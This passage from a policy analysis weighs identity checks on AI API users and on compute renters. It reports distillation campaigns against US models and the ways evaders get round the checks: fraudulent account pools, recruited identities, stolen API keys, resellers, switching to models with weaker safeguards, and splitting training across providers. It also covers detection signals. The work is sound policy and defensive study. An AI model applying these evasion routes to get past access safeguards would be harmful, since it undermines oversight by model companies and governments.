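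Nearly half of the firms did not collect the identification that the law required, according to *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds*, from BYU News at the university where Nielson worked. In AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), one of the researchers reported that, unexpectedly, firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same pattern among 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, and the two rounds together included over 12,000 requests, according to Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022).

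The experiment measured how firms responded to emails. Some firms that asked for no documents at first might have wanted them before completing a sale, so the share that would have sold an anonymous company may be lower.

Even much better compliance would leave gaps. If half of all providers skip the check, an evader who approaches them at random has a 75% chance of finding one of these within two attempts and a 97% chance within five. If only 5% skip it, the chance within ten attempts is still 40%. Among the 209 chip providers that SemiAnalysis tracked, 5% would be about ten companies. Evaders also need not search at random, because they can tell each other which providers skip the check.

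Some differences between chip rental and company formation make thorough customer checks more likely, and others make them less likely. A contract worth millions of dollars can pay for a proper investigation, and the November rule gives chip sellers a reason to ask providers questions that no supplier asks a company-formation firm. But a small provider with a large loan has more to lose by rejecting a big customer. Haranas reports that Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the new cloud companies to find profitability "a huge challenge". Providers in that position are the most likely to accept a doubtful answer from a customer.

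### Wrongful refusals

Every check also turns away some honest customers, and the number grows with the number of people checked. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check stops 80% of bad actors and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else.

| Who must pass the check | Customers | Bad actors among them | Bad actors stopped | Honest customers refused | Honest customers refused per bad actor stopped |
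|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every account at a model company | 100 million | 1,000 | 800 | about 1 million | about 1,250 |
| Accounts that ask for a risky capability | 1 million | 1,000 | 800 | about 10,000 | about 12 |
| Customers renting large numbers of chips | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | about 10 | fewer than 1 |

The check is equally accurate in each row. The results differ because bad actors make up 1 in 100,000 of all accounts, 1 in 1,000 of the accounts asking for a risky capability and 1 in 50 of the large renters. When almost all customers are honest, even a check with a small error rate wrongly flags far more honest customers than it catches bad actors.

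If every refused customer appealed and each review took an employee an hour, the first check would occupy about 500 full-time employees for a year, and the second about five. To reduce wrongful refusals to 10,000 while still checking everyone, the company would have to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.01%.

The second row assumes that all 1,000 bad actors ask for the risky capability. If half of them used ordinary features instead, as the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used its ordinary models, the check would stop only 400 and would still refuse about 10,000 honest customers. The third row assumes that one large renter in 50 is a bad actor. With two bad actors instead of 20, the check would stop one or two and still refuse about ten honest renters. Refusing a renter could also do much more damage than refusing an account holder, since the renter may lose a project worth millions of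 dollars while the account holder may only get a weaker model.

A 1% error rate across OpenAI's roughly one billion users would mean 10 million wrongful refusals. By contrast, 20 million H100s could supply at most about 26,000 customers with 758 each, and the number of large renters must be far smaller because a few developers use so much of the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise argued that very few organisations have the resources to develop frontier models, so most of a provider's customers need not face closer scrutiny.

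A model company could check fewer customers by limiting checks to its heaviest users. IT Masters Mag reports that just over 2,600 customers used at least 100 billion tokens each on Google's Gemini Enterprise in the past year, and about 75 used at least 10 trillion. Checking 2,600 customers thoroughly would be easy. But one run of AISI's simulated network attack used only 100 million tokens, so an attacker could repeat it hundreds of times without reaching a 100-billion-token threshold.

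### Which governments can make providers check

The five leading developers are American, and so are the largest cloud companies that resell their models. The US government could therefore require identity checks at nearly every source of the strongest hosted models. It can act quickly. After its order of June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models on the day the letter arrived. Other governments can regulate sales to their own residents, but they depend on the US government or the companies themselves for checks on users elsewhere.

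Authority over open-weight models is split among governments. Several leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese, and they have already given up control of the weights. A host answers to the government of the country where it operates. The United States could try to regulate foreign hosts through their American chips, as the November rule does for data centres, but a host can serve a model on far fewer chips than that rule covers.

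For computing power, the United States has authority over the companies that own 71% of the chips. It has used this authority less than it could. The November rule does not cover data centres on American soil, where US authority is clearest. It covers foreign operators on the basis that their chips are of American origin.

This approach works only while data centres need American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during the past year as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, partly because Nvidia had paused official exports there. A data centre that bought Huawei chips would not need an American seller's approval. For now this affects a small part of the world's AI computing power, because Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of it.

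The government of the country where a data centre stands can inspect the building, demand records and prosecute the operator, none of which American officials can easily do. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials could learn from these figures how many chips a data centre has and roughly how hard it runs them, but they would still have to ask who the customers are. If providers operate in 48 countries, as viabandwidth's directory indicates, complete coverage would need the help of dozens of governments. It would also need the Chinese government's help, because Haranas lists Alibaba with 4% of the cloud market and six other Chinese companies, among them Tencent and Huawei, with about 1% each. The Chinese government has little reason to enforce an American rule against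 Chinese customers.

OECD firms' poor results in the shell-company experiment suggest that legal authority does not guarantee careful checks. A regulator could test providers the same way. Officials posing as a subsidiary of a restricted company could ask each of the 209 providers on SemiAnalysis' list for 1,000 H100s and record which ones asked who owned the subsidiary. This test would be smaller than the shell-company experiment, in which researchers approached almost 18 times as many firms.

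## How each check is evaded and what signs evasion leaves

A customer can evade an identity check by finding a provider that never asks for identification, deceiving one that does, or getting what it sells through somebody else. Each method has drawbacks for the evader and leaves traces that a company or a government may find, sometimes months later. The fullest public record of evasion concerns Chinese AI companies that copied American models by distillation.

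### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had used Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

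Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence" by comparing internet addresses, the technical details attached to each request, and the systems that sent them. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step with each other, and Anthropic used the technical details to trace them to particular researchers at the company. The details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, the MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

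Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic published no logs and did not name the other companies that, by its account, saw the same actors on their own platforms. It also competes with the companies it accused. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Account records can show who sent the requests, but how the companies used the answers is an inference from the kind of prompts they sent.

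The US government made a similar accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that entities based mainly in China were copying American models using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", Asia Times reported. He promised to share information with AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) observed that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied, and that the public record did not show how much any Chinese company depended on distillation. The memo referred to government information but did little to change either point.

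In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a more specific account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and covers copying from GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

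Some details of the agencies' claims are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 could explain some of the list, but not the dates. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July. By 23 July, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, was reporting researchers' complaints that US officials had offered no evidence about that model. Moonshot would have had less than four weeks to collect the data and train on it. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that this is possible, but so short a period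 leaves little room for the data to have played a large role in K3's training.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It added that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. This response defends the technique but does not address whether the companies used false accounts to get around Anthropic's terms.

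Anthropic's September report on misuse describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, over nine times the February total for three companies. If the attributions are right, the bans and extra checks that followed the first disclosure did not stop the copying.

### False and borrowed identities

When a company asks only for an email address and a payment card, creating a fake customer costs almost nothing. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators ran a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and hard-to-trace payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved their traffic to a second one.

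The clearest sign of a false account is its behaviour when viewed alongside other accounts. The table shows the number of exchanges per account per day in four cases. The spring figures for Alibaba come from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers, as summarised in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
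|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one episode | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 days | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds, day and night. Six or 26 requests a day would be unremarkable for a programmer, so a limit on each account's use would have missed most of this traffic. An evader can stay under such a limit by spreading requests across more accounts.

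The company therefore has to look for accounts that act together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports some signs from the agencies' advisory: use that never pauses for sleep, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying details. The content of prompts can also reveal a campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

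If such signs lead Anthropic to suspect that an account resells Claude or operates from an unsupported country, it can now require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that evaders exploited most.

Evaders also get around document checks. Uren, drawing on a study of the Chinese market by the researcher Zilan Qian, reports that intermediaries forge documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who complete the check in person. A live selfie proves that the person on the passport exists and is present, but not that the same person will use the account.

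Recruiting real people costs more than inventing names. At $50 per recruit, a figure chosen only for illustration, a network of 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million. A large company could afford that, since training a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would cost about $11 million in chip rental at the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier. The delay might hurt the company more than the expense, because every banned account would need a new recruit. Identity checks would probably make distillation slower and more expensive for a company of Alibaba's size without preventing it, and would be a bigger obstacle to someone working alone.

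### Stolen accounts

A thief who uses someone else's account does not have to pass an identity check. Networks that resell access often rely on stolen API keys, according to Anthropic. The theft can show up on the real customer's account as an unexpected bill, or as requests at hours and from places that do not fit the customer's habits, so the customer may notice it before the model company does. Of the measures described earlier, keys that expire after a week limit how long a thief can use them, and physical security keys can prevent the theft.

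Strict verification makes account theft more rewarding, because a verified account is worth more to a thief when new accounts are hard to open. Accounts approved for work that the safeguards normally block are worth the most. A company that adds identity checks without better protecting logins may therefore push evaders from false accounts to stolen ones, which directly harms honest customers.

### Resellers

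Most people in China who want Claude buy it from resellers known as "transfer stations" rather than from Anthropic. Uren reports that university teachers, students, programmers and hobbyists use them and pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. The resellers keep prices down by collecting free sign-up credits, sharing one subscription among several users, and selling records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Some also charge for a leading model and supply a cheaper one.

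Evasion through a reseller therefore costs less than honest use, at least in money. Uren concludes that American efforts to disrupt the market will have limited effect, because the trade is profitable and AI companies are only some of its customers. The evidence so far supports him, though the cheapest methods depend on free credits and shared subscriptions, which model companies could restrict.

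A reseller's account often serves unrelated customers. In a biology case from Anthropic's September report, one account sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen such customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Mixing customers can also hide a distillation campaign, as when one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and blended its distillation requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to the organisation behind it before acting, so that the operator cannot replace accounts one at a time.

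When an account holder resells access to a model, the users may not know they are using it. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Moonshot's model, Kimi, had written them. Those customers could not have proved their identity to Anthropic, because they did not know they were using its model. The forwarding had a drawback for Moonshot, because it exposed its customers' confidential material to an American company. That material included surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic judged was probably connected with the Chinese military.

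In another case, Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company that did not disclose its parent. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. That is unusual for a Chinese business, and it is part of why Anthropic suspects the reseller was meant to collect conversations for training. A model company that asked corporate customers who owned them might have found the connection, though MiniMax could have hidden it by naming someone else as the owner.

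SenseTime bought finished conversations from data vendors. A company that does this needs no account, so identity checks on users can't stop it. The model company can only act against the reseller that recorded the conversations.

### Moving to another model

An evader blocked by one company can try a competitor. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's staff first tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable 5 but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They easily switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

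Anthropic saw the switch only because Z.ai kept using one of its models. Normally each company sees only part of a campaign, and the advisory says Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers for this reason. The three agencies urge model developers, cloud companies and gateways to compare what they see. According to a Just Security article, American developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust guidance allows competitors to tell each other. The article proposes a joint statement by the two US competition authorities, like one from 2014 that cleared companies to share information about cyberattacks.

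The agencies also recommend changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider can give less detailed reasoning, vary its style or quietly switch the account to a weaker model, which makes the answers less useful for training. This works even when the provider does not know who the customer is. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without being told, and so would have no reason to appeal. A visible request for identification is fairer to that customer, but it also warns a real evader.

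No identity check by a model company can stop a user from switching to an open-weight model. The user ends up with a model several months behind in capability, according to the measurements reported earlier, and the only sign left for the original provider is an inactive account.

### Subsidiaries and intermediaries at compute providers

A company that wants to rent thousands of chips under another name can create or buy a subsidiary, or pay an intermediary to sign the contract. Registering a company is cheap, but keeping up the pretence is harder because the new firm needs a plausible business, a bank and a source of money to pay a bill of millions of dollars. A provider can examine the resulting records of directors, loans and payments from a parent, and can notice when a customer with no history orders a large cluster. The November 2026 rule's questions about ownership and control address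 this method.

Renters have not always needed to hide. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud service although it could not lawfully buy them. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Reuters journalists found the arrangement in public Chinese procurement documents. American officials apparently had not checked those documents, and did not have to, since they then treated cloud rentals as outside the export rules.

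The November rule would miss a similar arrangement in an American data centre, and a university research group could do a great deal abroad while staying below the rule's limit.

### Rental in third countries

Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly after the United States stopped selling its best chips to China. According to National Law Review, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to supply computing to Chinese customers. It adds that some chips probably went on to China illegally, but customers had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally.

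A Chinese company that rented abroad depended on a foreign landlord and had slower connections to its own offices, but it did not have to hide much. The chips appeared in import statistics, and data centres on this scale are large buildings with large electricity supplies. The growth was visible for years before the November 2026 rule made the rentals a reason to refuse a sale.

That rule may now cause some of this business to be concealed. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had already set its own limit earlier in November, when it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A percentage limit is weak for a large site. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Chinese customers could still rent 4,900, or about 78 million TPP, more than six times the new threshold. A Chinese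 customer could also move to a country whose officials show less interest. The licence requirement for chips shipped to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil makes such a move more likely, though building a data centre elsewhere takes time and attracts attention.

### Division of work among providers

A customer can rent from several providers and keep each contract under the limit. Whether this works depends on the job. Running a trained model is easy to divide among providers, because each copy answers its own users and doesn't need to communicate with the others. A restricted company could therefore spread a large chatbot service over many data centres without exceeding the limit at any of them.

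A single training run is much harder to divide. The chips must keep combining the small changes they calculate to the model's weights, which takes a fast private network inside a data centre. Over the internet, they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Researchers reduce the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanging a compressed record of the changes and merging the copies.

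The largest run of this kind that researchers had published by early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Participants who did not need to know or trust each other trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at six operations per weight per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the revoked executive order, so volunteers on the internet are far from training a frontier model.

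A well-funded company would find this easier than those volunteers, because it can use a few large sites. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs about 2,100 H100s for 90 days. Three unconnected data centres could supply 700 each, and none would exceed 12 million TPP. The rule's provision on linked data centres may not cover separate businesses connected only by the customer's software. Training would be slower and require extra engineering work. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 50 sites, which is much less practical.

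Dividing a run also changes what each provider sees. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that a training run would send little data to the internet, but a divided run must repeatedly exchange large updates with other sites. A provider could notice this by looking for regular bursts of outside traffic from a busy cluster. Somebody would still have to add up the customer's rentals across providers to find the total, and the November rule does not appear to create a register for that purpose.

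### Buying or making the chips

A company that obtains its own chips no longer needs a compute provider. Some Chinese companies can buy certain American chips under licence. Others may get them through a third country, which means paying middlemen and risking the loss of the shipment. Smuggled chips can still be found after they are installed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States restricts, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Just 223 of these chips together exceed the November threshold, so even a small shipment matters. Checks on renters cannot detect such purchases. The relevant controls are export licences, inspections and the seller's questions about the buyer.

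Making chips is the evasion method that takes the most money and time. A Chinese company can design a chip and pay a foreign chip factory (foundry) to manufacture it. According to National Law Review, the November rule makes it harder for a foundry to treat such a chip as uncontrolled and ties the need for a licence to the designer. The foundry therefore has to ask who designed the chip, much as a data centre has to ask who rents its chips. The rule doesn't bind factories in China, and Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market makes manufacturing there the only method that US checks cannot reach at any stage.

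### What evasion costs and what it leaves behind

Evading checks on people who rent computing power costs far more than evading checks on people who use AI models. A person in China can buy access to Claude at a discount from a reseller that has already got past the checks, and thousands of customers share the cost of doing so. An evader can't split the cost of a hidden training cluster this way. Renting 37,000 H100s for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, before any spending on disguise.

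Such a cluster would draw about 40 megawatts, at the ratio of power to chips used earlier for CoreWeave. In May 2025 BIS guidance suggested closer scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts, so a site of that size ought to attract questions. But the 758 H100s at the November threshold would draw less than one megawatt, an ordinary load for a data centre. At that scale the evidence is mostly in contracts and ownership records, which a careful evader can falsify.

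A few model companies hold the records that show signs of distillation, and they have a strong commercial reason to look for copying of their own products. Signs of a disguised rental are in the hands of a compute provider that earns money from the customer and may prefer not to know. This conflict of interest is a good reason for the November rule to require chip sellers to question data centres, and it suggests compute checks need outside inspection more than API checks do.

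Evaders who are caught also recover more easily from losing model accounts than from losing rented chips. Alibaba's operators quickly replaced a banned pool of accounts. A company that lost a cluster of 37,000 chips in the middle of a run would have to find one of the few providers able to replace it, and that provider would have good reason to ask why the last one cut the company off.

Penalties could discourage both kinds of evasion, but diplomatic concerns have limited them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April accusation could complicate President Trump's visit to Beijing. Uren recounts that in June the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid a quarrel with China. As a result, companies whose accounts Anthropic bans have so far lost little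 besides those accounts.

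## Deciding between one check and both

How much a government gains by requiring both API verification and compute verification depends largely on whether an actor has to pass both. A company that copies a hosted model needs the model's answers and also chips to train on, so it has to pass both checks, and they reinforce each other. A hacker who wants help with an attack can choose between a hosted model and an open-weight model on a couple of rented servers, and will choose the one whose check is easier to get past.

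### Passing both checks or choosing one

Suppose, for illustration, that an actor has a 0.4 chance of getting past API verification and a 0.5 chance of getting past compute verification. An actor that needs both a model's answers and rented chips must get past both checks, so its chance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If either is enough, the actor has a 0.5 chance by trying only the compute provider. If it tries both, it fails only when both checks catch it, so its chance is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7.

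The table shows how these chances change if companies tighten one or both checks until an actor has only a 0.1 chance of slipping past.

| Actor | Starting point | API check tightened to 0.1 | Compute check tightened to 0.1 | Both tightened to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must pass both | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Picks the easier one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tries both, needs one | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

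If an actor must pass both checks, halving its chance of passing either one halves its chance of passing both, so a government can improve whichever check is cheaper to improve. Tightening API verification does nothing against an actor that can choose between the checks and was going to rent chips anyway. When actors can choose, the government should spend its money on the check that is easier to fool until the two are about equally hard to fool.

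Multiplying the chances assumes that an actor that fools one company is no more likely than others to fool the second. But a well-made shell company with real directors and a bank account might fool both. If every actor that passed the model company's check also passed the compute provider's, the chance of passing both would be 0.4, and the compute provider's check would add nothing. Two checks add most when they examine different evidence, such as how an account behaves and where a renter's money comes from.

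Repeated attempts also raise an actor's chance of passing. With five independent attempts at each check, an actor has a 0.92 chance of passing API verification at least once and a 0.97 chance of passing compute verification. Its chance of passing both is 0.89, up from 0.2 with one attempt at each. How quickly a rejected actor can try again therefore matters about as much as the accuracy of a single check, which is a good reason to limit each verified person to one account.

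### Three actors

A foreign company that wants to build a strong model by distillation comes closest to having to pass both checks, but it may have other ways to get answers and chips. It can buy recorded conversations from a data vendor, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct attacks. Instead of renting chips abroad, it may be able to buy them under licence, smuggle them, or rent them in the United States, where the November 2026 rule does not apply.

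Each alternative source of answers makes a stricter check less useful. Suppose a data vendor gives the company a separate 0.5 chance of getting enough answers. Its chance of getting them from at least one source is then 0.7, and its chance of getting both answers and chips is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If stricter API verification cuts its chance of getting answers through the API to 0.1, its chance of getting both answers and chips falls only to about 0.28. Without the vendor, that chance would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. A government that wants API verification to hinder distillation therefore also has to act against resellers and data vendors.

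An individual who wants one dangerous answer never has to pass both checks. The strongest hosted models come from about five companies, and the individual can try them all. If the chance of success at each is 0.4, the chance of succeeding at one or more is 0.92. If one company tightens its check enough to cut the chance there to 0.1, the overall chance falls only to 0.88. If all five do, it falls to 0.41. A shared minimum standard would achieve much more than an excellent check at a single company.

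Once an open-weight model can give the same answer, the chance of success is close to 1 whatever the five companies do. Compute verification does not lower that chance for someone who rents only two servers.

A domestic developer that trains a dangerous model alone never faces API verification, and it always passes compute verification because its identity documents are genuine. Money spent on improving either check is therefore wasted in this case, and only a report of how much computing power the developer uses could reveal the training.

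A developer can own chips instead of renting them, so a duty to report training runs would have to cover any run above a certain size, whoever owns the chips.

### Whether copying undermines chip controls

Distillation matters to governments partly because it might weaken existing chip controls. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that distillation lets Chinese developers close the gap that US chip controls are meant to preserve. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, observers who do not know about the distillation conclude that its engineers found a way around the controls through innovation. According to Anthropic, such advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both ordinary training and distillation.

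Anthropic's argument requires that copying answers reduces the number of chips a company needs, but not to zero. If copied answers could fully replace chips, chip controls would be useless against a company with enough accounts, and if they saved no chips, they could not help a company that was short of them. The argument includes no estimate of the reduction.

The companies' requests support the idea that the answers were valuable. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that Claude acted as the judge in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on getting a model to use software tools. A company without Claude would have had to pay people to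 write and grade such material or build its own systems to do it. The companies also replaced thousands of banned accounts, which suggests they thought the answers were worth the trouble.

There is much less evidence of what they gained. A Bloomberg report, published by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, noted that the three American companies had not shown how much of China's progress relied on distillation. The companies pointed to the number of large-scale requests as evidence of how common the practice is, but that number is weak evidence of how much a model improved. The report also cited an anonymously sourced estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, but this measures lost business rather than gains in capability.

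By a rough calculation, the answers that the three companies copied could not have replaced the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge body of text. Anthropic's February report counted about 16 million exchanges for the three companies together. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the total would be 32 billion tokens. That is less than 3% of the roughly 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet. The copied answers would have been more useful in the later stage, in which a smaller amount of well-chosen material improves reasoning and coding. The gain could still have been large, because the quality of the material matters greatly at that stage.

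The later stage can need surprisingly little computing power. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a 72-billion-weight model once on 32 billion tokens takes:

6 × 72 billion × 32 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

At 35% of their peak speed, 758 H100s could do this in about 15 hours. A company could therefore use the copied answers to improve a model it already had, or an open-weight model that somebody else had trained, without coming near a threshold on chips. Reinforcement learning would need more computing power, because the company's model has to make many attempts at each task on chips the company owns or rents.

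Anthropic's claim that copying at scale requires advanced chips is therefore true for some uses and doubtful for others. It is strongest for a company that trains a new model from scratch, and weakest for one that trains an existing model further on copied answers.

For a new model, the question is whether copying saves enough chips to bring a company below the legal limit. If a training run would need 2,100 H100s for 90 days without copying, and copied answers cut that by a third, it would still need 1,400 chips, nearly twice the November rule's threshold of 758. Copying would have to save about 64% of the chips to bring the run below the threshold. Nobody appears to have published measurements that show whether such a saving is realistic.

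American developers could measure how much computing power distillation saves. Anthropic says leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, so they could train one model with a stronger model's answers and another without them, then report how much more computing power the second needed to do equally well. If the saving was large, chip controls would work poorly unless model companies also kept distillers out. If it was small, API verification against copying would mainly protect American companies' sales, and governments would have less reason to make ordinary customers identify themselves.

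For now, compute verification looks like the more important check on a foreign company that builds a large model from scratch, since the company cannot skip the first stage of training. API verification matters more when a company already has a good model and wants to improve it.

### How the November 2026 rule reaches models

The November 2026 rule mainly concerns chips, but part of it depends on who will use the models trained on them. The rule applies to computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight's account of the rule's introduction, "for" covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or supplies models to one.

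Suppose a Korean software company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to build a model for a Chinese bank. The company has no Chinese owner, so a check on its identity and ownership would find nothing wrong. Under the rule, however, the computing power is for the bank, and a chip seller that has reason to know about the arrangement needs a licence. Chip sellers must "Know Thy Customer's Customer", according to the subtitle of National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

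The law firm Katten calls this looking through the contract counterparty. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to have customers state what they will use the chips for, including any model training. It also recommends contracts that forbid resale and restricted use and let the data centre audit, suspend or drop a customer. A statement alone is weak evidence because a customer can lie. The right to audit is more useful, but a model company may not want the data centre to see its customer list.

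The word "providing" could make the rule much broader. If it means only handing over a copy of a model, the rule affects relatively few customers. If it also means selling access through an API, a company that hosts a model on rented chips abroad has to know whether its API customers are Chinese. In effect, its compute provider would be requiring it to verify those customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering remote access that customers use to "train or supply" models for restricted companies, which fits either reading.

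It is also unclear how to measure such a customer against the threshold. A host with 2,000 H100s has about 32 million TPP, which is over the threshold of 12 million. If Chinese customers account for 2% of its requests, their share is about 0.6 million TPP. Counting the host's whole cluster would bring in many companies with a few Chinese users, while counting only the share that serves restricted companies would leave out most of them. BIS could specify which measure applies when it revises the rule.

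The November rule extends to some uses of models but removes a control on the models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule deletes this classification and a related provision that extended US control to some weights produced abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changes little in practice.

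An American company could train a model in its own American data centre and sell the weights to a Chinese company. The November rule would not apply, because nobody would have rented chips abroad, and the classification that covered such weights no longer exists. Other US laws might block the sale. The Commerce Department could also send the company a letter requiring a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June, but only if officials learned of the sale in time.

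The government therefore has a general rule for computing power and case-by-case orders for models. A general control on model weights would cover a model wherever a company trained it, but it would be harder to enforce because files are much easier to send abroad than servers.

### What providers could tell each other

A model company and a compute provider each see part of what a distiller does, and sharing information would make it harder to pass both checks. Return to the actor with chances of 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose the model company later identifies half of the actors that slipped past it and warns the compute provider, which such an actor can then fool with a chance of only 0.1. The actor's chance of getting both answers and chips falls from 0.2 to:

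0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.12

A warning could even help against an actor that needs only one of the two. If the model company always warned the compute provider after refusing an actor, an actor that tried the company first and then the provider would have a 0.46 chance of success instead of 0.7. This works only if the provider can recognise the identity the actor uses.

The useful information differs with who holds it.

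| From | To | Useful information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Other model companies | Payment details, internet addresses and repeated prompts from banned accounts | Competition law; customers' privacy |
| Model company | Compute providers | The company behind a distillation campaign and when it collected the answers | The model company may have blamed the wrong company |
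| Compute provider | Model companies | Rented servers that send a model large numbers of requests | Promises of confidentiality to the renter |
| Compute provider | Other compute providers | A customer's total rentals; why an earlier provider dropped it | Competitors would learn each other's customers and sales |

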